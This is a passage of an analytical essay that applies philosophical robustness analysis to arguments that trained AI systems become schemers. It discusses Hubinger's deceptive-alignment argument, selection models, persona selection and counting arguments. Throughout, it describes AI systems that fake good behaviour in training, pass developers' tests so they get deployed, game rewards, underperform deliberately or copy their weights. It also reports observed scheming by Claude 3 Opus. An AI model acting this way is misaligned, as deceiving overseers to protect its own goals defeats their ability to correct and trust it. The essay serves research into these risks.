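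Zhang and Liu used three seeds for most results, and the main effects barely changed between them. Muon's lead on the rarest pair, for example, fell by 12.2 to 13.0 points each time. Three seeds are enough to check a large average effect, but too few to reliably find rare outcomes. If one training run in ten produces a network with some unusual property, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no such network. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

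Training a language model that many times takes a lot of computation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its models, which are small by current standards, took about 20,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. The paper's error bars show variation in the answers across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across repeated training runs.

### Data order

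Researchers can measure path dependence by keeping the data and loss fixed and changing only the order or the accidents of training. Order gives an especially clear test of posterior sampling. If D₁ and D₂ are two batches of independent examples, then

P(f | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(f) · P(D₁ | f) · P(D₂ | f),

and swapping the batches changes nothing. A learner that draws from this posterior can't depend on which batch came first.

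*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of training data affects language models with 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments). For about a tenth of the documents, an AI system wrote a short first-person reflection that judged the document by a written set of principles. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in the final phase. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens in total, and both then received the same training as assistants.

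The model with early reflections followed the principles more closely than the model with late reflections. When values conflicted, the former ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the latter put learning and creativity first, as models without any reflections did. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, early exposure reduced the rate of risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late exposure did. Both helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but late exposure helped more.

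The comparison isn't perfect, because the second model read the annotated documents twice, the second time only as context for the reflections. But a gap of 19 points is still a serious problem for any conclusion about values that treats the training data as one unordered collection. In a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. If posterior sampling were an approximation that improves with scale, the gap should have been smaller in the larger model. However, two sizes don't establish a trend, and the amount of data changed along with model size.

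### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining

Tice and colleagues studied how training text about AI affects a model's later behaviour. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions matched situations in the added documents, and others came from textbooks for which they had generated no documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

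| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. When the prompt also included an instruction to behave well, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of pretraining therefore lasted through this fine-tuning.

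That is compatible with the simplicity prior if the theorist conditions on all the training data, but not with arguments that compare the description lengths of two goals without accounting for that data. By the earlier rule for adding description lengths, the relevant length is K(goal | knowledge), which pretraining can change. A result that is harder to interpret is that, after fine-tuning, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that such text may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training. The extra text could shorten the description of "avoid this behaviour" as well as that of "behave this way".

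They also found that adding documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. But late reflections didn't improve Minder's results on dilemmas. The studies used different kinds of text and different tests, so both findings may be right.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effects of earlier text can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who chose crews for trading voyages by following a charter, and a second copy on text about dispatchers who maximized profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both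 rules, so the earlier text determined which one each copy followed.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The first copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. The simplicity prior correctly predicts the direction of both changes, since in each case only the opposite rule fits every fine-tuning example. But if a rule must fit perfectly, one that fails 164 examples should have zero probability, and the second copy still followed the old rule in nearly half of the conflicts. It may have learned a mixture of the two. In conversation, the charter-trained copies described and endorsed the charter about equally with and without the conflicting examples, so their statements were a poor guide to their behaviour.

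In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Text about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The increase was smaller when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the text and left only descriptions.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result from fine-tuning even though the tasks still fitted both rules. Baines and colleagues tested this on a different model, with about 26 billion weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, earlier training on text about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit. The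 control was trained on less additional text, 50 million tokens instead of 190 million, but that can't explain why the difference shrank when only the later stage changed.

The conclusion that earlier training text determines which motive a model acts on fails Earman's rule here. The effect held when fine-tuning was the only later stage, but it nearly vanished under reinforcement learning. The pretraining effects that Tice and colleagues measured have not been tested this way, because their later training included no reinforcement learning of this kind.

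Other later stages can reduce some behaviours and increase others. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models trained to behave badly in various ways and trained them to answer related questions consistently. This generally reduced emergent misalignment and the exploitation of flaws in reward schemes, but increased flattery. How long a behaviour lasts may also depend on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much more robust.

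The stages of training also interact, as molecular size and attraction do in the gas. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of early reflections shrank if the later assistant training didn't match the character the reflections expressed. Someone who restored pretraining text and assistant training separately would miss this interaction.

In the table, "survives" means the conclusion held in the experiments described here, which mostly used small or medium-sized models. The last column lists what those experiments did not test.

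| Restored feature | Survives | Fails | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of optimizer | Shallow networks learn short parities and miss very long ones | Which cue or rare pattern a network relies on is the same for every optimizer | Whether the optimizer changes a language model's goals |
| Early stopping | Shallow networks miss the hard rule when most inputs are irrelevant | A network that fits its data has settled on one method | Effects on a language model's values |
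| Random seeds | Large average differences between training conditions | None of the conclusions tested | Properties that appear in a small share of runs |
| Data order | Reflections on principles make jailbreaks less successful | A model's values depend only on the total data | Whether the effect of order keeps growing with scale |
| Fine-tuning after pretraining | Text about AI affects later choices; models can still state rules they read earlier | Earlier text settles which rule a model follows, even when a few later examples conflict | Behaviour in long tasks with real consequences |
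| Reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning | Models can still recall rules they read earlier | Tasks that fit two rules equally well leave the balance between them unchanged | Much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks |

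## Judging agreement among several models

Nobody can restore every omitted feature of training at once, and population biologists have the same difficulty with living things. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would take a lifetime each. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything. Levins proposed using several simple models instead, each with different false assumptions but with one biological assumption in common, and described theResulting truth as "the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

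Philosophers use the term "robustness analysis" for checking whether different models lead to the same conclusion. The method can be applied to AI, where people who understand training differently sometimes reach the same conclusion about the goals of future systems. How much their agreement supports that conclusion depends on which assumptions they share.

### From a shared result to a conditional

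Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, divides the practice into steps, using models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the numbers of prey V and predators P follow

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how well they turn food into offspring. Both populations rise and fall forever, but their averages over time are V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators on average. Now suppose that a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7. The averages become 700 prey and 80 predators, so the spraying has increased the number of prey. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

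The first step is to check whether other models give the same result. If the environment can support at most 2,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, so they were an artefact of the simplest model. But spraying still raises the number of prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the number of predators from 75 to 52. The principle also holds in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

Theorists next look for the structure that produces the result in every model. Here, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. This supports the conditional claim that, other things being equal, if two species have this structure, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Theorists then interpret the mathematics as a claim about real animals and look for conditions under which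 that claim fails. To predict what will happen in a particular orchard, they also have to show that its species have this structure and that nothing else interferes.

Levins also described a case in which agreement was misleading. Two models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. In both, the same parameter controlled how fast a small population grows and how fast an overcrowded one crashes, which nobody had intended. Adding outside predation to one of the models can reverse the result. If the environment supports 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1 a year, raising the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

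### What agreement among false models is worth

Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) objects that agreement among models is no substitute for data. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, scientists may know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A shared result is certain to be true only if at least one of the models is true. But scientists turn to robustness analysis because all their models contain false assumptions, so it seems to fail in the cases where they need it.

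Levins replied that observation is still part of the method, since biologists use it to choose the shared assumption and later to test the predictions. Weisberg accepts the objection for arbitrary collections of models, and agrees that robustness analysis finds conditional statements without confirming them. Confidence in the Volterra principle has other sources, mainly the past success of this kind of mathematics in describing populations. Arguments about AI are weaker here, because nobody has a comparable record of predicting a system's motives from description lengths.

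Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, argue that philosophers who treat robustness analysis as a way to confirm causal claims have greatly exaggerated its power. They consider it a method of discovery instead, partly because models of the same thing usually share untested assumptions. In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh adds a dilemma about replacing a suspicious assumption. If the replacement is true, the modeller can rely on the new model without needing it to agree with the old one. If the replacement is also false, the modeller still has a false assumption to worry about.

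Agreement among models is weaker evidence when shared assumptions lead them to make the same errors. Suppose that a model yields a conclusion with probability 0.9 if the conclusion is true of real networks, and with probability 0.3 if it is false. If the odds start out even, one model that yields the conclusion raises them to 3:1. A second model that agrees raises them to 9:1 if its errors are independent, but if it shares all the first model's errors, it was bound to agree and the odds stay at 3:1. Ten agreeing models with independent errors would give odds of 59,049:1, while ten that share all their errors would still give 3:1. If there is a 50% chance that the second model merely repeats the first and a 50% chance that its errors are independent, its agreement raises the odds from 3:1 to about 4.4:1.

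Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend robustness analysis by arguing that modellers try to capture a real mechanism and vary the assumptions around it. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) examines their argument that agreement among models with independent false assumptions would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them almost certainly weighs that much, because the person's weight causes the readings. But the truth of a conclusion doesn't cause a mathematical model to yield it. Anyone who uses figures like 0.9 and 0.3 therefore has to explain why a model would be more likely to yield the conclusion if it were true.

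Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong standard. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen of other shapes moved too. He then wondered whether something in living matter caused the motion, but powdered minerals also moved. These experiments were nearly identical, so a hidden fault in one would probably have affected the others. They were still good evidence because each ruled out a rival to the explanation physicists eventually accepted, that molecules of the liquid push the particles around.

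The same applies to models. Suppose one model has raised the odds of a conclusion to 3:1, or 75%. The other 25% consists of a 20% chance that the conclusion is false and follows only from assumption A, and a 5% chance that it is false and follows only from assumption B. If the conclusion still follows in a new model that keeps B but drops A, that rules out A as the source and raises the odds to 75:5, or 15:1. A model that differs in one assumption can thus raise the odds more than one with completely independent errors. If the chance had been 5% for A and 20% for B, the odds would have risen only to 3.75:1.

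### Hubinger's argument from two kinds of training

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that gradient descent will produce schemers by default. He was unsure how path-dependent training is, though he leaned slightly towards weak path dependence, so he made a separate argument for each case. Both compare three kinds of network that behave perfectly in training:

- An internally aligned network has the intended goal built in.
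- A corrigibly aligned network has a goal that points to whatever people want, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned network, or schemer, has some other long-term goal and behaves well in order to pursue it later.

Under strong path dependence, it matters which changes improve performance fastest. Hubinger supposes that a network first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. To become internally aligned, a network would have to perfect its substitutes before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because improving an adequate substitute adds little to performance and most of the early gains come from learning about the world.

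Corrigible alignment requires a pointer to the right thing, and many pointers are almost right. For example, a duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person if people raised it. Gradient descent would have to correct many such errors. But turning the network into a schemer takes one change, from wanting coins in the current game to wanting coins for all time. If the network already understands its training, it can work out that behaving well now will let it collect coins later, so its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows.

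Under weak path dependence, the outcome of training depends on how simple and how fast the finished program is. Hubinger argues that simplicity favours schemers, because a schemer can have any long-term goal, including one with a very short description. Schemers are slower, though, because they have to reason from their own goal to good behaviour. He expects simplicity to matter more, citing evidence that the smallest translation networks that fitted the training data generalized worst.

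This is an argument by cases, which avoids Orzack and Sober's objection if one of the cases is true. Because the cases are alternatives, the overall probability is an average of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose that weak path dependence has a probability of 60% and makes scheming 80% likely, while strong path dependence has a probability of 40% and makes scheming 60% likely. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72%. Treating the two cases as independent evidence and starting from even odds would give 4 × 1.5, or 6:1. That is about 86%, which is more than either case supports.

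The cases also share several premises. In both, training is so demanding that the network must fully understand a complicated objective, and the network knows how its training works and can pursue long-term goals. Hubinger compares the same three kinds of network each time, although he doesn't claim that the list is complete, and he assumes that training can change a network's goal without changing its knowledge. If there is a 50% chance that all these premises hold, and a 10% chance of scheming when they don't, the 72% probability of scheming falls to 41%.

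Weisberg's method helps identify the structure behind the agreement. A schemer gets the intended behaviour by reasoning from knowledge that it needs anyway, so training doesn't have to build in the intended goal or a pointer to it. This saves training steps under strong path dependence and bits under weak path dependence. The conditional would be that, other things being equal, training reaches schemers more easily than networks with the intended goal if it requires full understanding of a complicated objective and a network can combine that understanding with almost any long-term goal to behave perfectly. Hubinger notes that this conditional is weaker when the objective is as simple as predicting text, because training may then build the objective in without difficulty.

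By Schupbach's standard, the agreement rules out one rival explanation, that scheming looks likely only because the simplicity argument ignores the route training takes. The conclusion could still come from one of the shared premises. Hubinger also describes path dependence as a continuum, and the agreement doesn't cover everything between the two cases.

### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from reinforcement learning. In this model, a pattern of computation inside a network gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another AI model. Several motives would lead the agent to earn as much reward as possible. It might want the reward itself, or something close to it, such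 as being selected for use. It might be a schemer that wants to be deployed because that would help it make paperclips later. Or it might have a combination of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scorer.

An agent with the intended motive may get less reward than agents with these other motives. If some of the tests contain errors, an agent that honestly tries to write good programs will sometimes get less reward than one that writes whatever passes. Hubinger, by contrast, assumes that networks with the intended goal perform perfectly.

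Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian updating. A motive's probability depends on how well the resulting behaviour does in training and on what they call implicit priors, which cover everything else. If a schemer and a reward-seeker behave identically in training, selection doesn't change the odds between them, just as conditioning on data doesn't change the odds between two functions that fit the data. The odds then depend only on the implicit priors, which include a preference for simple motives and the argument that schemers can have many more goals than reward-seekers. Anyone who uses these two to conclude that scheming is likely is repeating Hubinger's argument for the case of weak path dependence, so the agreement between the two models is almost no extra evidence. Among the other implicit priors, speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, and pretraining may favour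 the intended motive.

The model has one route to scheming that doesn't depend on simplicity. Developers test their systems before releasing them, for instance by offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer and gets caught, while a schemer that wants to be deployed may decline. Suppose developers would release 60 reward-seekers and 10 schemers without testing, and their tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers but only 20% of the schemers. Six reward-seekers and eight schemers remain, so the schemers' share rises from one in seven to more than half.

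This argument needs no assumption about which goals are short, so it can support Hubinger's conclusion even if description length is the wrong measure. The two arguments aren't fully independent, because both assume that training produces some schemers and that they understand their situation. Schemers may fail the tests if they can't tell a test from a real opportunity, and those that deliberately do poor work or try to copy their own weights put their deployment at risk.

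Mallen and Shlegeris think their model won't be very helpful if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, if training penalizes an AI system early on for one way of cheating, the system may never try a subtler version that would have received more reward. The model also leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about its own goals and revises them. Mallen has since acknowledged that reflection might be the dominant influence on AI motives. Hubinger's argument doesn't cover reflection either, so agreement between the two can't show that scheming would persist after a system reflects on its goals.

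### Selection among characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model has to learn during pretraining to simulate the people and fictional characters in text in order to predict it. In their account, later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer to its request.

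This explains why training on insecure code can produce broad misbehaviour, since someone who secretly adds security holes to a program is more likely to be malicious. It also explains why the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code, because an honest programmer would then write it too. A preference for short rules doesn't obviously predict this difference.

The account resembles the simplicity prior in form. In its strictest version, later training conditions the pretrained model's distribution over characters on the new examples. Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing an existing character is a simple way to fit those examples, so they too rely on a bias towards simplicity. The difference is that simplicity here depends on what the model has already learned. A character it has learned takes few extra bits to select, while a goal that no character in the training text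 has pursued may take many, even if its description is short.

They therefore expect dangerous motives to be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment, rather than arbitrary goals. Scheming is still possible if training selects a character who schemes. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded it. Scheming could therefore come from pretraining text, regardless of how many goals a schemer could have.

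This account has more direct evidence than the other models. For example, researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and this feature also controls much of the misbehaviour that appears after training on bad examples. But the strictest version of the account is probably false. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model only had to predict how the coin landed, and it gave an 88% chance to the outcome that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Over many such texts, the version before later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances, so later training had changed the model's predictions about more than the Assistant's own lines.

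Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the account covers, and whether it will hold as training uses more reinforcement learning. Networks have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so training can make a network good at pursuing a goal without a character to build on.

### Which agreements are independent

| Model | What decides between motives that fit training equally well | Is scheming the default? | What it shares with the simplicity prior |
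|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, weak path dependence | Simplicity and, to a lesser extent, speed | Yes | It applies that prior to goals |
| Hubinger, strong path dependence | Which change improves performance fastest | Yes | Full understanding, and goals that can change separately from knowledge |
| Behavioral selection | Implicit priors and developers' tests | No, one of several possibilities | Simplicity is among the implicit priors |
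| Persona selection | Characters learned in pretraining | No, it depends on the characters | Reusing a character is a simple way to fit the examples |

All four models imply that good behaviour in training doesn't establish a system's motive. This agreement is reliable because it depends on little more than the fact that training based only on behaviour can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. The claim that scheming is the default is less robust. It still follows when the assumption about path dependence changes, but not if the available motives are mostly those of familiar characters, as the persona account holds. The persona account may be wrong about future systems, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that the assumption to test is that almost any long-term goal is as easy for training to produce as its short description suggests.

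The models also come from people who know one another's work. Hubinger credits Shlegeris with the analogy behind his three kinds of network and also commented on a draft of the persona account. The models are therefore more likely to share assumptions than models built by strangers, though this doesn't make any of them wrong.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views of which goals are available. Researchers could pretrain one language model on ordinary text and another on text without stories or discussions of scheming, then train both on tasks that a schemer would do well. They could then measure how often each behaves worse when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but they asked models to pick an action and didn't test for scheming. Hubinger treats the complexity of a schemer as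 roughly fixed, so his argument for weak path dependence predicts little difference, provided that both models still understand their training. The persona account predicts less scheming in the model trained without text about it. If both schemed equally often, that agreement would matter a good deal, because it would rule out the explanation that models scheme only because their training text described scheming.

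## Applying the tests to the simplicity argument for scheming

The simplicity argument for scheming depends on nearly every assumption examined so far. The intended goal is one particular goal and may be complicated, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. If training favours simple networks, it should favour schemers.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith assessed this argument in a 2023 report on scheming. His estimates are for networks that pursue goals, know they are in training, and have learned from long and varied tasks, so they don't cover a network trained only to predict text. A falsifiable version of the conclusion is that if developers train a network of the kind Carlsmith considers until it behaves perfectly, it is more likely to be a schemer than to have the intended goal, because the simplest goal that motivates scheming is simpler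 than the intended one.

### World model, optimization procedure and goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger makes the argument more precise by dividing a network into three parts:

K(network) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimization procedure) + K(goal).

The world model is what the network knows, and the optimization procedure is its way of working out how to achieve a goal. Any network that does well on difficult tasks needs about the same world model and procedure, so these terms cancel in a comparison between two networks. Under the simplicity prior, the odds are then

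P(schemer) / P(intended goal) ≈ 2^(K(intended goal) − K(simplest long-term goal)).

This compares only the simplest network of each kind, which Hubinger considers a good approximation for simplicity priors. A more complicated training objective takes longer to describe, which lengthens the description of the intended goal but not the schemer's, so the odds of scheming rise. Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is. Developers might have to make up 10 bits or 10,000, which the formula converts to odds of about a thousand to one and 10^3,010 to one.

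The decomposition assumes what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", meaning that training can change the goal in the slot while the rest of the network stays the same and starts pursuing the new goal. Hubinger doesn't necessarily expect real networks to look like this, but he thinks the conclusions will carry over.

### What 50 bits are worth

Carlsmith first estimates how much capacity a network could save by having a simple goal. Suppose that 1% of a network's trillion weights represent concepts about as complex as honesty, and that they represent at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights, so leaving out the concept of honesty would save at most a millionth of the network's capacity. But a schemer needs that concept to pass for honest. The relevant length is therefore K(goal | knowledge), the extra description needed to turn a concept the network already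 has into a goal.

We can picture a goal as a pointer to a concept the network has already learned, an instruction such as "pursue that". Pointing to a complicated concept needn't take a longer instruction than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. It may be harder to learn than the concept of pleasure, but for someone who has learned both, it isn't obviously harder to pursue. Schemers gain a simplicity advantage only if some concepts are easier to point to than others, as they would be if the network kept them in a numbered list. Suppose the intended goal is at position 12,634, which takes 14 binary digits to write. Numbers up to 100 take at most seven, so a scheming goal among the first hundred entries would be simpler by at least seven bits.

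To put an upper bound on the advantage, Carlsmith supposes that the network has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could serve as goals. A 50-bit string can identify any one of them, so an efficient network needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average. If the intended goal's pointer is of average length and the simplest scheming goal's pointer needs almost no bits, the schemer saves about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights. He concludes that the difference is probably very small.

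Carlsmith does not make the following calculation. Under a simplicity prior, the odds between two goals depend on the difference in their description lengths in bits, not on the share of the network those bits occupy. Suppose the upper limit on probability, 2^(−aK+b), is tight for both goals, where K is description length and a sets how fast probability falls as K grows. The constant b cancels, so a 50-bit advantage gives odds of 2^(50a) in favor of the simpler goal.

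| Slope a | Odds in favour of the simplest scheming goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.5 | About 34 million to 1 |
| 1 | About 10^15 to 1 |

The same 50 bits can make the argument overwhelming or fairly weak, depending on the slope, which the argument leaves open and nobody has measured for goals in a large network. If the slope is gentle, the conclusion might not hold when gradient descent replaces random sampling. The MNIST comparison allowed for that replacement to change the odds by up to a factor of 100 for common functions. A change that large could turn odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the schemer into about 3 to 1 against.

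The figures of a twenty-billionth and 10^15 to 1 correspond to two ways that Carlsmith thinks simplicity could matter. It might matter only because a simple goal frees weights that the network can use to earn more reward. In that case, the savings are 50 weights out of a trillion, which is negligible. Or training might favor simple networks even among those that earn the same reward, and then the 50 bits go into the exponent, giving odds of 2^50, or about 10^15, to 1. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling. He compares training to a person who searches hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences, and he would predict their choice from the price. That seems reasonable, but the argument for scheming concerns networks that all behave perfectly in training, which are like houses that cost the same, so price can't decide between them.

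### Maximizing hydrogen

If the slope is steep enough to make schemers very likely, it should also determine their goals. Carlsmith points out that training should then produce the simplest possible long-term goal, whether or not it is related to the training tasks. His example is maximizing hydrogen, though he doesn't claim this is the simplest goal. A network trained only to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen instead. If pointing to hydrogen takes 5 bits and pointing to gold coins takes 20, a slope of 1 makes the hydrogen goal about 33,000 times as probable, while a slope of 0.1 makes it less than three times as probable.

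Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, and common stories about schemers give them goals connected to their training, such as having gold for all time. The few relevant observations don't support it either. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rarely schemes, but when it does, it acts on values related to animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness in others. Neither looks like the simplest goal a network could have. These observations count only slightly against the prediction because they come from one model in situations that researchers designed.

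One could reply that concepts become simpler to pursue if they were important in training, but this would also apply to the intended goal and the reward, which are among the most important things in training. Carlsmith notes that training might still select a scheming goal if it was both important in training and simpler than these two, but the advantage would no longer come from having every possible goal to choose from.

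Strong selection for simplicity also weakens a schemer's reason to behave well, which is partly to keep training from changing its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a network that wants gold coins forever will lose that goal whatever it does. Hubinger suggested in discussion that such a network might still behave well, because there is some chance that its goal is the one training favours. Carlsmith doubts that a network would behave well for this reason if it can tell its goal isn't the simplest.

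### Counting goals and counting functions

A related argument, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, relies only on the number of goals, not their simplicity. Many more goals lead to scheming than to good behaviour for its own sake, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. A gentle slope doesn't weaken this argument. If all 2^50 concepts have 50-bit pointers and all but one motivate scheming, no goal is simpler than any other, but the schemers together are still about 10^15 times as probable as the exception at any slope.

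In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. Far more functions overfit than generalize, so training should produce networks that overfit.

They illustrate this with the task of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. A function drawn at random from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining pairs right, out of nearly 100 million. Networks trained on the 992 problems nevertheless generalize to new ones. The parallel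 argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

Neural networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% right on a test where guessing would have got 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad networks were close by in the space of weights.

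Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes. The principle is roughly right if the outcomes are a die's faces, but wrong if they are all the angles at which the die could come to rest, because a die almost never balances on a corner.

In his report, Carlsmith had already raised doubts about the strict argument because it neglects how strongly training selects. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can cut the possibilities in half. A hundred extra steps would offset the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. But these steps can offset it only if schemers perform slightly worse, for example because they spend time on extra reasoning.

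Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. A network could become a schemer in many ways, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have said the same about overfitting. In the discussion of their essay, Carlsmith agrees and thinks this would have been reasonable, but he uses an analogy to argue that counting's failure there tells us little about scheming. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we know that counting would have misled us about his leisure, but this tells us little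 about what he eats.

The rarity of overfitting counts against scheming only if training favours some property that generalizing networks have and schemers lack. Carlsmith thinks the obvious candidate is simplicity, which schemers may also have. Hubinger goes further in the same discussion and says he expects deception because overfitting is rare, since he sees deception as a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

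Hubinger also objects that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count programs, whose unused bits can take any value. A program that adds correctly only on the training problems has to recognize them, and a list of 992 randomly chosen pairs takes about 18,000 bits. A program that adds every pair doesn't need this list, so it leaves thousands more bits free, and a random program is far more likely to contain it. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization. The same calculation undermines another of Belrose and Pope's parallels, that overfitting is simpler because the network can give one constant answer to every new problem, since the network would still have to distinguish new problems from training problems.

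Hubinger's count can favour schemers even if each scheming goal is more complicated than the intended one. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify and each scheming goal takes 50, of which the first 10 make the network pursue something in the long term and the other 40 specify what. Each scheming goal is then about a million times less probable than the intended goal. But there are 2^40 of them, with a combined weight of 2^(−10), so schemers as a group are about a million times more probable. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every string of 40 bits specifies a workable goal. If only one string in a million did, schemers as a group would be about as probable as the intended goal.

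Belrose replied that a prior favouring short programs is a substantive assumption and not indifference. Program length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity for networks, as suggested by their difficulty learning parity, which a short program can compute.

The parallel with overfitting refutes any argument that relies on treating all functions that fit the data as equally likely, including the strict counting argument if its defenders justify it by indifference alone. It doesn't refute arguments based on counting programs or weight settings, since such a count can predict both generalization and scheming. The failure of one similar argument somewhat weakens the hazy argument but doesn't refute it, because its conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial weight.

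### The goal-slot dispute

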